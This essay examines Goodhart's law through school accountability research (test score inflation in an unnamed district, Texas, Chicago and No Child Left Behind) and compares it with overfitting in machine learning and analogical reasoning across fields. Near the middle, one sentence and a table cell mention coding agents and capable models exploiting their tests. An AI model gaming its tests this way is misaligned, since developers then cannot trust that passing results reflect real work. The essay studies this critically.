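A test includes only a few dozen of the thousands of questions that could be asked about a subject. Teachers who know what kinds of question to expect can teach to the test. If fractions always appear as shaded circles, pupils can practise shaded circles and may then struggle with a test that uses number lines.

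Narrowing the curriculum means dropping what the test leaves out. If a mathematics teacher stopped teaching estimation, for example, a second test that covers estimation would show a smaller gain or even a loss. A school might also move time from science to mathematics, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of effort would predict. The gain in mathematics could then be entirely real, but a second mathematics test would not detect the loss in science.

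Excluding low-scoring pupils from a test raises the average without any pupil learning more. If five pupils score 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90, their average is 60. If the school finds a reason not to test the lowest scorer, the average becomes 67.5. A second test exposes this only if all five pupils take it.

Finally, a teacher can cheat, for instance by changing wrong answers on the answer sheets after the test, which raises scores without changing what the pupils know.

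Pupils may also just try harder once a test matters. The extra marks may not appear on a test without stakes, in which case they count as inflation under the definition above. But if the pupils were careless before, the new score is more accurate.

### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) is the classic study of score inflation. It examined third-graders in a large, poor urban district that used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. Both tests report scores in grade equivalents, which express performance as years and months of schooling. A score of 3.7 was average for a third-grader at the time of year the tests were given.

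| Year | Mathematics test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

The drop in 1987 is hard to interpret, because the new test was unfamiliar and its publisher had set the national average more recently, when pupils were doing better. The comparison within 1990 is more informative. The score on the old test, adjusted to newer national averages, was 3.7. These schools were therefore at the national average on the test they had abandoned and six months ahead of it on the test they had been preparing for.

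To check whether pupils had made less effort on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave 136 pupils a second version of the new test, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. The median in mathematics was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official version. Practice could have hidden some loss of effort, but the similar scores make low effort an unlikely explanation for a six-month gap. They also suggest that teachers had prepared pupils for the kind of question on the test rather than for particular questions.

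The researchers also wrote a test that had the same content as the new one but included open-ended questions. They used results from two other districts to allow for its greater difficulty. In mathematics, pupils scored seven months lower on this test than on the official one, and three months lower in reading.

Reading results were less consistent. The median school's score on the new reading test had risen by only a month since 1987, and in 1990 it was about the same as on the old test. The gaps in mathematics also varied a lot between schools. One school scored more than three years lower on the old test, while five of the 36 scored slightly higher on it. So subtracting six months from every school's result would not have corrected the scores.

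*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, calls the evidence for inflation "less than abundant" and points out that its main target, the 1991 study, names neither the district nor the tests, so the study can't be repeated in the same place. The researchers withheld the names because they had promised confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because of the political risk. Readers who distrust the study for this reason can look at Texas and Chicago instead.

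### Texas and the national assessment

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state released the questions each year, and the next year's questions were very similar.

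*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests a national sample of pupils, each of whom answers only some of the questions. It publishes no scores for individual schools, so a school has little to gain by preparing for it.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. Pupils in Texas were therefore reading somewhat better, but the TAAS exaggerated the improvement by a factor of two or three. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved on NAEP by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than the country as a whole. The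 gains on the TAAS were larger still, although they cover slightly different years.

In 1998, white fourth-graders scored a full standard deviation above black fourth-graders in reading on NAEP, and the gap had grown slightly in four years. On the TAAS, the gap was about half that size and shrinking. Some pupils were getting nearly every TAAS question right, which would have limited the gains of the best-scoring groups and narrowed the gap artificially. Klein and colleagues also think schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. That is plausible, but Koretz and colleagues had found almost no link between a school's ethnic composition and its decline on the old test.

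*RAND versus RAND*, an article in the education policy magazine Education Next, contrasts the paper by Klein and colleagues with an earlier study of Texas, also from RAND, which it says celebrated the state's NAEP gains. The newer paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election. The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Klein and colleagues explain that the earlier researchers compared NAEP scores across states after adjusting for differences between their pupils, and Texas tended to come out ahead. A state can do well on that comparison while its own test overstates its progress.

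Accountability also depends on whether test scores show which schools are doing well. In 20 Texas schools, Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth-graders three other tests a few weeks after the TAAS. A correlation of 1 means that two tests put everyone in the same order with proportional gaps, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Among individual pupils, the TAAS mathematics score had a correlation of 0.46 with another mathematics test. Among school averages, where correlations are normally higher, it was 0.02. School averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other. On these figures, an official who ranked the schools by the TAAS would have learned almost nothing about their ranking on the other tests. But 20 schools from one part of the state are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions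 from them.

### Which skills improved in Chicago

Neither study shows what the pupils had become better at. The economist Brian Jacob could examine this in Chicago because he had pupils' answers to individual test questions. In 1996–97 the city's public schools began requiring pupils in grades three, six and eight to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills before moving up. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national average in reading, and its staff could then lose their jobs.

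*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) reports that by 2000, scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.20 higher in reading than earlier trends and the mix of pupils would have predicted. Other large cities in the region had no such rise. Pupils also took a state test that did not count towards promotion or probation, and scores on that test kept rising at roughly their earlier rate.

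To see where the gain came from, Jacob compared pupils who took an identical version of the Iowa test before and after the policy. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic, but only 1.7 points on more complex ones such as estimation and interpreting data. It rose by 5.7 points on computation with fractions and did not rise on some kinds of word problem.

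Whether this gain is score inflation depends partly on what the authority wants pupils to learn. Pupils who have learned to add fractions have gained a real skill, and the Iowa test measured it. Much of the gain counts if the goal is arithmetic, but most of it doesn't if the goal is solving unfamiliar problems.

In reading, pupils improved about equally on every kind of question, but they improved more on the last fifth of the test (6.7 points) than on the first fifth (3.6 points). Jacob attributes the difference to stamina, arguing that pupils who used to give up now concentrated to the end. More guessing could account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of the overall gain.

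Schools also changed who took the test. By 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points, an increase of 14 to 24 per cent, and many of these pupils' scores didn't count. The increase was greatest in the lowest-achieving schools, which were most at risk of probation. Yet Jacob's estimates of the gains hardly changed when he included the excluded scores, which suggests that exclusion was not the main source of the higher scores.

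### Catching teachers who cheat

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt looked for cheating in the same city's records. Jacob and Levitt combined two signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation. The first is a large gain one year followed by a small gain or a loss the next, because pupils cannot keep knowledge they never had. They ranked each class's average gain against other classes from 0 to 1 and calculated

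(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If its pupils were at 0.60 next year instead, as they might be after a year with a good teacher, it would get 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06.

The second sign is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same string of answers to hard questions that those pupils would usually get wrong. The two signs are nearly unrelated in ordinary classes, but in the most extreme classes they occur together far more often than expected by chance. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

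In 2002 city officials allowed a trial of the method. A few weeks after the official test, they retested over 100 classes under conditions that prevented cheating.

| Classes | Reading gain since 2001, official test | Reading gain since 2001, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random selection (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

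The average gain across the city was 14.3. Classes with large gains and suspicious answers lost more than half their gain on the retest, while those with large gains and normal answers kept all of theirs. So the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching, at least in extreme cases, but it often misses milder cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, they caught it only 4 per cent of the time.

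When the stakes rose, cheating increased in classes that had been doing badly but did not change significantly in classes above the average. By the strictest definition, 1.1 per cent of class results were suspect. For a class one standard deviation below average, the two parts of the 1996 policy raised the probability of a suspect result by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points. Jacob reports that the extra cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the city's higher scores. Most teachers and pupils seem to have raised scores by legitimate means.

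### Gains on a test that carried no reward

In 2002 the No Child Left Behind Act extended accountability to every state. It required annual tests in reading and mathematics and aimed to make all pupils proficient by 2014. Schools that received certain federal funds and kept missing their targets faced increasingly severe sanctions. If accountability only inflated scores on state tests, the law should have had no effect on NAEP scores.

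Scores might have risen without the law, so Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states that already had similar accountability policies with states that had none. The law changed much less in the first group. Suppose both groups had been improving by 1 point a year. Five years later, the states new to accountability have gained 11 points, which is 6 above their trend, and the others have gained 7, which is 2 above theirs. The estimated effect of the law is the difference, 4 points. This comparison removes the effects of anything that changed both groups equally, such as new national teaching standards in mathematics.

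By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by 0.22 standard deviations, and both weak and strong pupils gained. In eighth grade, the mathematics gains were smaller and went mostly to pupils who had been doing badly. There was no consistent evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

An earlier study by Lee, with a similar design, concluded that the law had no effect. Dee and Jacob reply that Lee had data only up to 2005 and failed to identify several states that already had such policies. They also checked whether families changing schools or states keeping weak pupils out of NAEP had biased their results, and found no evidence of bias. The fourth-grade mathematics result seems to me fairly solid evidence of real learning, since preparation for state tests is unlikely to explain so large a gain on a different test.

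State scores may still have been inflated. Fuller and colleagues, whose work Dee and Jacob review, found that the gap between state and NAEP results widened after the law. Learning and score inflation can increase at the same time, in which case pupils are still better off.

One could have predicted the widening gap from the Goodhart-type regularity. But the regularity gives no reason to expect that fourth-graders would improve in mathematics and not in reading, or that the national law would produce gains on a low-stakes test when Chicago's policy had produced none for younger pupils. Jacob suggests that mathematics depends largely on school, whereas reading also depends on families and much else outside school. That would explain why mathematics responds more to pressure on schools. It would also fit the larger inflation that Koretz and colleagues found in mathematics, because both good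 teaching and coaching can raise scores in a subject that teachers can influence. This explanation comes from knowledge of schools rather than from the general regularity.

Score inflation alone is also not enough to condemn an accountability policy, because such policies are cheap. Jacob puts the annual cost of Chicago's policy at about $447 per pupil, including summer school and repeated years. He compares it with a Tennessee experiment in which cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15 raised achievement by about 0.20 standard deviations, at an estimated $3,501 per pupil per year. At those prices, accountability would be as cost-effective as smaller classes if it raised real learning by about 0.03 standard deviations. Chicago's state test results show no sign of even that small a gain, while the national gain in fourth-grade mathematics was far larger. The calculation does not include any harm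 to subjects and pupils that the tests leave out.

### Did learning stall or fall?

The weak form fits some of this evidence. In Chicago, the rewarded score rose steeply while the state test stayed on its earlier path, and in Texas, reading improved about as much as it did elsewhere. However, these studies compare periods or places with different policies, and none tests what happens as the stakes are raised in steps. They can show that a policy produced little learning, but not that learning rose at first and then stopped rising. In fourth-grade mathematics under the national law, the pressure had not yet become useless.

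The strong form requires learning to fall as pressure increases. Schools in the 1991 study scored four months lower on the old mathematics test in 1990 than in 1986, but this does not necessarily mean that pupils had learned less. Teachers last had a reason to prepare pupils for that test in 1986. If coaching had added four months to the 1986 score, pupils in 1990 could have known just as much mathematics and still scored four months lower.

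The same problem affects Chicago's state test. Once Jacob allows for earlier trends, the policy appears to have lowered scores on it slightly. But before 1995, schools had regarded the state test as the one that mattered, and newspapers had published comparisons of the results, so some of the decline may reflect a shift in coaching to the Iowa test. State scores dropped by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in mathematics in the highest-achieving schools, which had little to fear from probation, but showed no significant change in the lowest-achieving schools, which were under the most pressure. This pattern also doesn't fit the strong form, which would predict a decline where pressure was greatest.

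According to research by Neal and Schanzenbach that Dee and Jacob describe, Chicago pupils near the pass mark improved after the national law, while those at the bottom did the same as before or worse. A school judged by its pass rate gains nothing from a pupil who improves but still fails, so it has a reason to concentrate on those who might just pass. A measure that counted every pupil's progress might avoid this problem.

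The evidence on average reading and mathematics scores mostly suggests that accountability did not cause net harm. NAEP scores rose in Texas, and the national law raised NAEP mathematics scores. In Chicago, scores rose even in science and social studies, which the city's policy didn't cover, though only by a quarter to a half as much as in reading and mathematics. None of these studies measured art, music or curiosity, so they can't rule out losses there that outweigh the gains.

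More seriously, accountability may leave some pupils worse off overall. Chicago's policy did not require schools to hold pupils back in grades four, five and seven, but in 1997 they held back two and a half to three times as many pupils in those grades as before, though from a base of only about 1 per cent. Jacob found little good evidence on the long-term effects of repeating a year or entering special education. If a school wrongly places a child in special education and the child's score no longer counts, the school's average goes up, and any harm to the child is missing from the figures officials use to judge the policy.

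## What carries over from one field to another

If the same regularity causes trouble in several fields, a remedy that works in one might work in the others. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein likens overfitting to what happens when schools teach to the test or when institutions pay scientists a bonus for each publication. Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about limiting overfitting, so he suggests trying their methods on institutions.

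### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its examples as well as the pattern they share. Suppose a developer trains a program on 800 labelled photographs of cats and dogs (the training data) so that it can label new ones. With enough training, the program may memorise that a particular blurry photograph shows a dog. This raises its accuracy on the training data (the proxy) but not its accuracy on new photographs (the goal).

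To notice this, the developer keeps another 100 photographs, the validation data, out of the training and checks the program on them after every round. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Rounds of training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 73% |
| 20 | 90% | 82% |
| 60 | 100% | 76% |

The developer then uses the version from round 20. This is early stopping, which Sohl-Dickstein calls the most effective single tool against catastrophic overfitting. The last 100 photographs are the test data, which the developer uses only once, for a final estimate. The 82 per cent is slightly too high, because the developer chose the version with the best validation score and part of that score was probably luck.

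Overfitting also depends on a model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can represent. Sohl-Dickstein trained models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to fit a curve to the same ten points. The 4-parameter model can't pass through every point. The 10-parameter model passes through all of them but swings wildly elsewhere, so it would make the worst predictions for new points. The 10,000-parameter model also passes through all ten, but it runs smoothly in between.

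A model with 10 parameters generally has only one exact fit to 10 data points, even if that curve swings wildly between them. With 10,000 parameters there are infinitely many exact fits, and common training methods tend to settle on a smooth one. Both models score perfectly on the training data, so we can't use that proxy to determine which curve is better.

Sohl-Dickstein calls his examples from public life "possibly facile" and says he is not claiming that all his proposals are good ideas. He expects the analogy to prove useful only if some remedies for overfitting also work outside machine learning. This test is demanding because almost any institutional failure can be described as overfitting after the fact. He cites no trials of his proposals outside machine learning, so the essay doesn't show that the analogy passes.

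### What overfitting leaves out

*Constructing Goodhart* is a forum post about building a simple model of Goodhart's law. One reader commented that overfitting is a simple enough example and has a rich literature on remedies. Someone replied that most of these remedies "are specific to overfitting" and don't generalise to problems in management.

The post's example shows why. Planners judge a factory by the number of nails it makes, but the value of the nails also depends on their size and strength. The count is a good proxy if the manager raises it by buying more machines, since nothing else changes, but not if the manager switches to a smaller mould, which makes the nails smaller. If the planners suspected overfitting and counted again in an unannounced week, they would get the same high count, because the factory really does make that many nails. A fresh sample can reveal that a score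 was a fluke, but this score was accurate, so the planners needed to weigh the nails to find the problem.

The same thing happened in the school district Koretz and colleagues studied. Pupils did almost as well in mathematics on a second version of the official test with new questions, but about half a year worse on the district's old test. Developers usually check a model for overfitting by testing it on new examples of the same kind. A similar check in the district would have used only the second version and found very little wrong.

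Overfitting also involves nobody who is trying to beat the measure. A teacher may change a lesson because of a test, but training a model on a photograph of a dog doesn't change the photograph. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme defines the adversarial mechanism by other agents' reactions. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) separates the task of bringing a measure closer to the goal from the task of stopping people from gaming the difference that remains. Remedies for overfitting come from a setting where the second task doesn't arise.

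This objection limits the analogy with overfitting more than comparisons between fields. Developers whose coding agents exploit their tests now face a problem much like an examiner's, and they may learn more about it from examiners than from textbooks on curve fitting.

### When a likeness supports a prediction

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the less familiar case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, the known similarities form the *positive analogy* and the known differences form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* is the set of features of the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the less familiar one. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921.

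Research should gradually sort the neutral features into positive and negative ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which matched real hydrogen atoms well at first but failed for atoms with more than one electron. In the comparison between overfitting and schools, the positive analogy includes improving a score on a limited sample of questions, while the negative analogy includes teachers' reactions. Whether early stopping would help schools is part of the neutral analogy until someone tries it there.

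Counting the similarities between two fields doesn't settle whether a finding carries over from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the philosopher Peter Achinstein's example that "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known similarities and the predicted one, and no known essential difference.

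Her causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as colour and a crooked path. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too, although he had no causal account of why. He added, "Let the experiment be made." Sohl-Dickstein's analogy similarly makes some of his remedies worth trying without showing that they work.

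A remedy that worked in a good trial may fail elsewhere. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, describe how smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee but failed in California. California introduced them quickly and on a large scale, so it had to hire less experienced or less well-trained teachers and take rooms from other activities that had also helped pupils. Hardie and Cartwright use the term "helping factors" for the conditions a policy needs in order to work, which here included enough good teachers and enough rooms. In a passage from their book reproduced in *Causal inference and random trials* (2013), they warn that causal principles "differ from place to place and from time to time".

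In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) adds that whether a policy carries over can depend on how abstractly it is described. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about feeding children and supplied extra food, and malnutrition fell. A programme in Bangladesh copied it and had little success. Families there often gave the child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which then went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in some households the mother-in-law decided who ate what. It may well be true in both countries that children benefit when whoever controls the food knows about nutrition and gives them extra. Teaching mothers put this principle into practice in Tamil Nadu but not in much of rural Bangladesh.

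A more abstract description makes it easier to find a principle that two fields share, but one must then work out what counts as an instance of it in the new field. A description so abstract that it would fit any case makes no predictions. Cartwright makes a similar complaint about economic models that explain all behaviour as maximising utility and let the modeller decide in each case what utility is.

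### The three fields compared

The most relevant differences between the three fields concern who is doing the optimising and what anyone can find out about the result.

| | Machine learning | Social media ranking | School accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who optimises? | The developer, through training or selection | The platform, and creators who want to rank higher | Teachers and heads, under pressure from an authority |
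| Does the measured party react? | Fixed data don't; capable models can exploit tests | Yes, creators change what they post | Yes, by teaching, coaching, excluding pupils or cheating |
| Can anyone check the goal? | Very well for labelling photographs, less well for helpfulness | Partly, by asking users | Partly, with a different test |
| Can pressure be reduced? | Yes, and the developer can restore an earlier version | Yes, but users keep the accounts they followed, and revenue may fall | Yes, but by changing policy, and pupils can't get the year back |
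| How fast is feedback? | Often minutes to weeks | Days for clicks, months for attitudes | About a year for scores, decades for adult life |

Overfitting on a fixed set of photographs is the easiest case in every row. The photographs don't change in response to the model, the developer can check whether the goal is being met after each round, and a mistake wastes only some computing time.

### Warnings and curves

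The warning that a rising proxy may no longer track its goal transfers well between machine learning, social media ranking and education. It requires only that each field have an imperfect proxy and some pressure on it. Acting on the warning usually takes little effort, since it means checking the goal separately, and a check that finds nothing wrong does little harm.

Goodhart's law is less reliable as a prediction. Sohl-Dickstein's strong version predicts that optimisation will eventually make results much worse than if nobody had optimised at all. Standardised testing can make overall educational outcomes worse, as he says, but American accountability policies don't seem to have worsened average achievement in reading and mathematics.

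Transferring the shape of a curve between fields requires a further assumption. Someone who expects learning to rise and then fall as the stakes increase, as a gold reward score does with more optimisation, assumes that errors in school tests behave like errors in reward models. According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are, and nobody has measured this for a school system.

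Overfitting follows different curves depending on what is increased, so there is no single curve to apply to other fields. Performance on new data often improves and then gets worse as training time increases. In Sohl-Dickstein's example, predictions go from reasonable to terrible to good as the number of parameters increases. Applying this to schools would require deciding whether higher stakes are more like extra training time or extra parameters, and the analogy gives no basis for choosing.

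The starting point matters too. *Constructing Goodhart* suggests that most real organisations have already made all the improvements that have no downside, because everyone agrees to those quickly. Pushing further on one measure must then make something else worse. A factory with too few nails and a culture of needless perfectionism could still gain for a while from making more nails, but a factory that began with a mould for giant, useless nails could improve both number and size by shrinking the mould. A newly trained model may be more like the second factory, and an old institution more like the first. If so, institutions should get fewer easy early gains than models do, though this is a guess.

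### Remedies

Of the methods used against overfitting, held-out checks have the best record outside machine learning. The retests in Chicago, for example, helped separate cheating from good teaching. Studies that compare state tests with a national one rely on the same principle. Education researchers were using such checks by 1991, so the overlap is better evidence that both fields need the method than that one learned it from the other.

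However, these checks detect a problem but don't necessarily improve anyone's learning, and no trial has come to light that compares what pupils learned under school authorities that added an independent test and under those that didn't. Rewards must also not depend on the check. If an authority pays schools for results on the second test, teachers will prepare pupils for that one as well. Platforms face a similar choice with surveys. Ranking posts by what users say they want may give a better feed, as in the experiment by Milli and colleagues, but the platform then needs another way to check that feed.

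Early stopping requires a held-out check and the power to act on it. Sohl-Dickstein's proposals for public life mostly lack the check. He suggests short deadlines for funding proposals, a halt to trading when share prices become too volatile, and press blackouts in the 48 hours before an election. A deadline or a blackout takes effect whether or not results on the real goal have started to get worse. The trading halt comes closer because it responds to a signal, but stable prices aren't the purpose of a market. In Cartwright's terms, "stop when an independent measure of the goal gets worse" might be a principle that holds widely, but a press blackout isn't an instance of it.

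A more faithful version for schools would raise the stakes in small steps, give a different test to a sample of pupils each year, and stop when their results level off. This would be slow and noisy. With 1,000 randomly chosen pupils a year, the year-to-year change in the average has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, which is about as large as the national law's average yearly effect on fourth-grade mathematics (0.22 standard deviations over about five years). Testing more pupils would reduce this error, but the authority would still have to separate the effect of the stakes from everything else that changed that year. No trial of this kind seems to exist. Facebook did something similar less formally when it reduced the weight of reaction emojis.

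Adding noise works differently on people than on models. Developers add random jitter to a model's inputs or parameters so that it can't rely on incidental details. Surprise quizzes, the classroom version that Sohl-Dickstein recommends, work only if students know a quiz might come and so study in advance. Hardie and Cartwright make a similar point about cameras in car parks, which should be visible if they work by deterring thieves and hidden if they work by helping the police catch them. A classroom experiment could easily test whether surprise quizzes reduce cramming, but Sohl-Dickstein doesn't cite one.

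He also proposes a lottery for competitive schools and jobs, in which a candidate's chance of an offer is inversely proportional to the sum of their rank and the approximate number of top candidates. If there are 10 top candidates, the person ranked 10th has a weight of 1/20 and the person ranked 11th has 1/21, a difference of about 5 per cent. With a strict cut-off for ten places, only the person ranked 10th would get in. Under the lottery, candidates therefore have much less reason to spend weeks polishing an application to move up one rank.

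But the lottery also discards information. With 100 applicants, the first offer would go to one of the top ten only about 28 per cent of the time. If the ranking is merely noisy, as with the employer who hires on interview scores, the top candidate still has the highest expected ability, so the lottery lowers the expected ability of those chosen. The lottery makes sense only if it prevents enough wasted effort or gaming to compensate. No known trial has compared that benefit with the loss in ability.

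Penalties are harder to transfer because people, unlike a model's parameters, can reorganise to avoid them. In machine learning, a common penalty grows with the square of each parameter, which discourages extreme values. Sohl-Dickstein suggests a court fee that grows with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation brings. If one lawsuit costs $1, then 10 cost $100 and 1,000 cost $1 million. But a company with 1,000 lawsuits could create 100 subsidiaries that bring 10 each, which would reduce the total fee to $10,000.

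The fee would also be the same for a company that sues to intimidate its critics and a charity that brings the same number of good cases. A penalty on large parameters helps because extreme values often indicate fitting to noise, and the fee would need a similar justification, namely that bringing many lawsuits usually indicates abuse. Sohl-Dickstein counts anything that adds friction or extra cost as a form of this remedy, including progressive taxes and a charge for each email. That covers so many policies that it gives little guidance about which would help. No known trial has tested this remedy against proxy failure either.

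Sohl-Dickstein recommends both restricting capacity and increasing it. His examples of restriction include limiting campaign spending and allowing lobbying groups at most ten people. He recommends increasing capacity because the model with 10,000 parameters did so much better than the one with 10. His examples here include research into clean energy and removing all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone else, though he says he would consider the loss of privacy dystopian. He warns that making institutions blindly better at pursuing the wrong goals is a terrible idea.

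For the ten points, one can choose between more and less capacity by comparing the number of parameters with the number of points, but a school has no equivalent of either number. The advice can still be read more modestly. The largest model can fit the proxy without distorting everything else, and a school with spare teachers and hours might likewise prepare for a mathematics test without cutting science. Researchers could test this by giving some schools extra teaching time while keeping the stakes the same, then measuring the subjects that don't count. The class-size experiment in Tennessee increased capacity, but it wasn't designed to answer this question, and no trial designed to answer it has been found.

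### Numbers

A number is the hardest thing to carry over, even when the policy and the measure stay the same. Cartwright explains this with a simple equation. For a person u, the outcome is

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u),

where X is the policy, b is how much it does for that person, and a and W cover everything else. A randomised trial that changes X by one unit measures the average of b over the people in the trial. But b depends on the supporting factors, so its average depends on how common those factors are.

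Suppose a teaching method raises pupils' scores by 10 points where teachers know it well and lowers them by 2 where they don't. If 80 per cent of pupils in the trial have a teacher who knows it well, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points. In a district where only 20 per cent do, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points. The method works the same way in both places, but the trial average greatly overstates what the district would gain. Planners would do better to train teachers in the method than to look for a district that matches the trial. Jacob's comparison of Chicago's accountability policy with smaller classes is weak because it applies a result from one place to another. It takes the benefit of smaller classes from Tennessee, but California's experience shows that the benefit can disappear.

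Some numbers do transfer. Cartwright points out that Galileo could measure the effect of gravity on balls rolling down slopes and Euler could use the same constant a century later for cannonballs. Both could rely on a theory in which the constant was the same for balls and cannonballs. A trial or measurement can't establish that by itself. She quotes Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, who thought there were probably few "genuinely 'deep'" and therefore stable parameters in economics.

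No theory of this kind exists for the coefficients in the reward-model experiments, which don't carry over even from one way of optimising a language model to another. So a school authority that wants to know how high it can raise the stakes attached to test scores before the scores become misleading would have to begin by collecting data on its own pupils.

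## When a rough abstraction is good enough

An authority that hasn't collected those data still has to make decisions, and some of them don't depend on the missing numbers. Goodhart's law is an abstraction, which means it leaves out detail so that one statement covers many cases. Whether it leaves out too much depends on how it is used. The law may be too vague to decide how high an exam's stakes should be, but clear enough to justify adding a second exam.

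### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker defends an *adequacy-for-purpose* view, on which scientists should ask whether someone can use a model to do a particular job. Scientists usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, so there is little point in trying to confirm that the model is true.

Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use. Suppose forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate today if it leads them to a correct forecast, but it is adequate for their regular work only if they are very likely to be right whenever they use it in their usual way. Similarly, anyone who cited Goodhart's law in the 1990s to predict that Texas's test scores were inflated would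 have been right, but that doesn't make the law reliable for predicting that learning will fall.

A model has to suit its user, the method and the circumstances as well as the thing it represents. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to people who can't follow them. In one of Parker's examples, researchers comparing water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100 needed a model fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme. A model that is adequate for one purpose may also be inadequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes how climate scientists excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

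Joel Katzav, another philosopher, objects that this standard is too demanding, because we often can't tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term changes within a given margin of error. He would rather ask whether its results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. That seems right, but it makes the view easy to abuse, because almost any model is adequate for some undemanding purpose. Unless the purpose is fixed before the results are in, a defender of a failed prediction can always say that it was only meant to raise a possibility.

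Others worry that, on this view, a good model could be blamed for its user's mistakes, or accuracy could seem unimportant. Parker answers that an inadequate result may be a reason to change the method instead of the model, and that a purpose often requires accuracy.

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the adequacy-for-purpose view to data. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a newer objection that is harder to answer. Adequacy for purpose, Wallis argues, can be a poor test when one group produces the data and another uses them, as in an example from research on microbes. Exam boards could face the same difficulty, since they publish scores without knowing every decision that people will base on them, and so could anyone who passes on a proverb.

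### Generality, realism and precision

The ecologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that precision has drawbacks, which is a reason to leave a claim rough when the rough version is adequate. A faithful model of several interacting, evolving species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to us.

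Biologists would like their models to be general, realistic and precise, but Levins thought they couldn't maximise all three at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and made precise predictions about particular populations. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, writing general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or that it bends a certain way, and his predictions compared groups, such as tropical and temperate species.

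Research on proxies divides in roughly the same way. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models are precise and describe real systems, but only in one set-up. The theorems are precise and fairly general, but they rest on unrealistically simple models. The Goodhart-type regularity covers real cases in many fields, but it is not quantitative.

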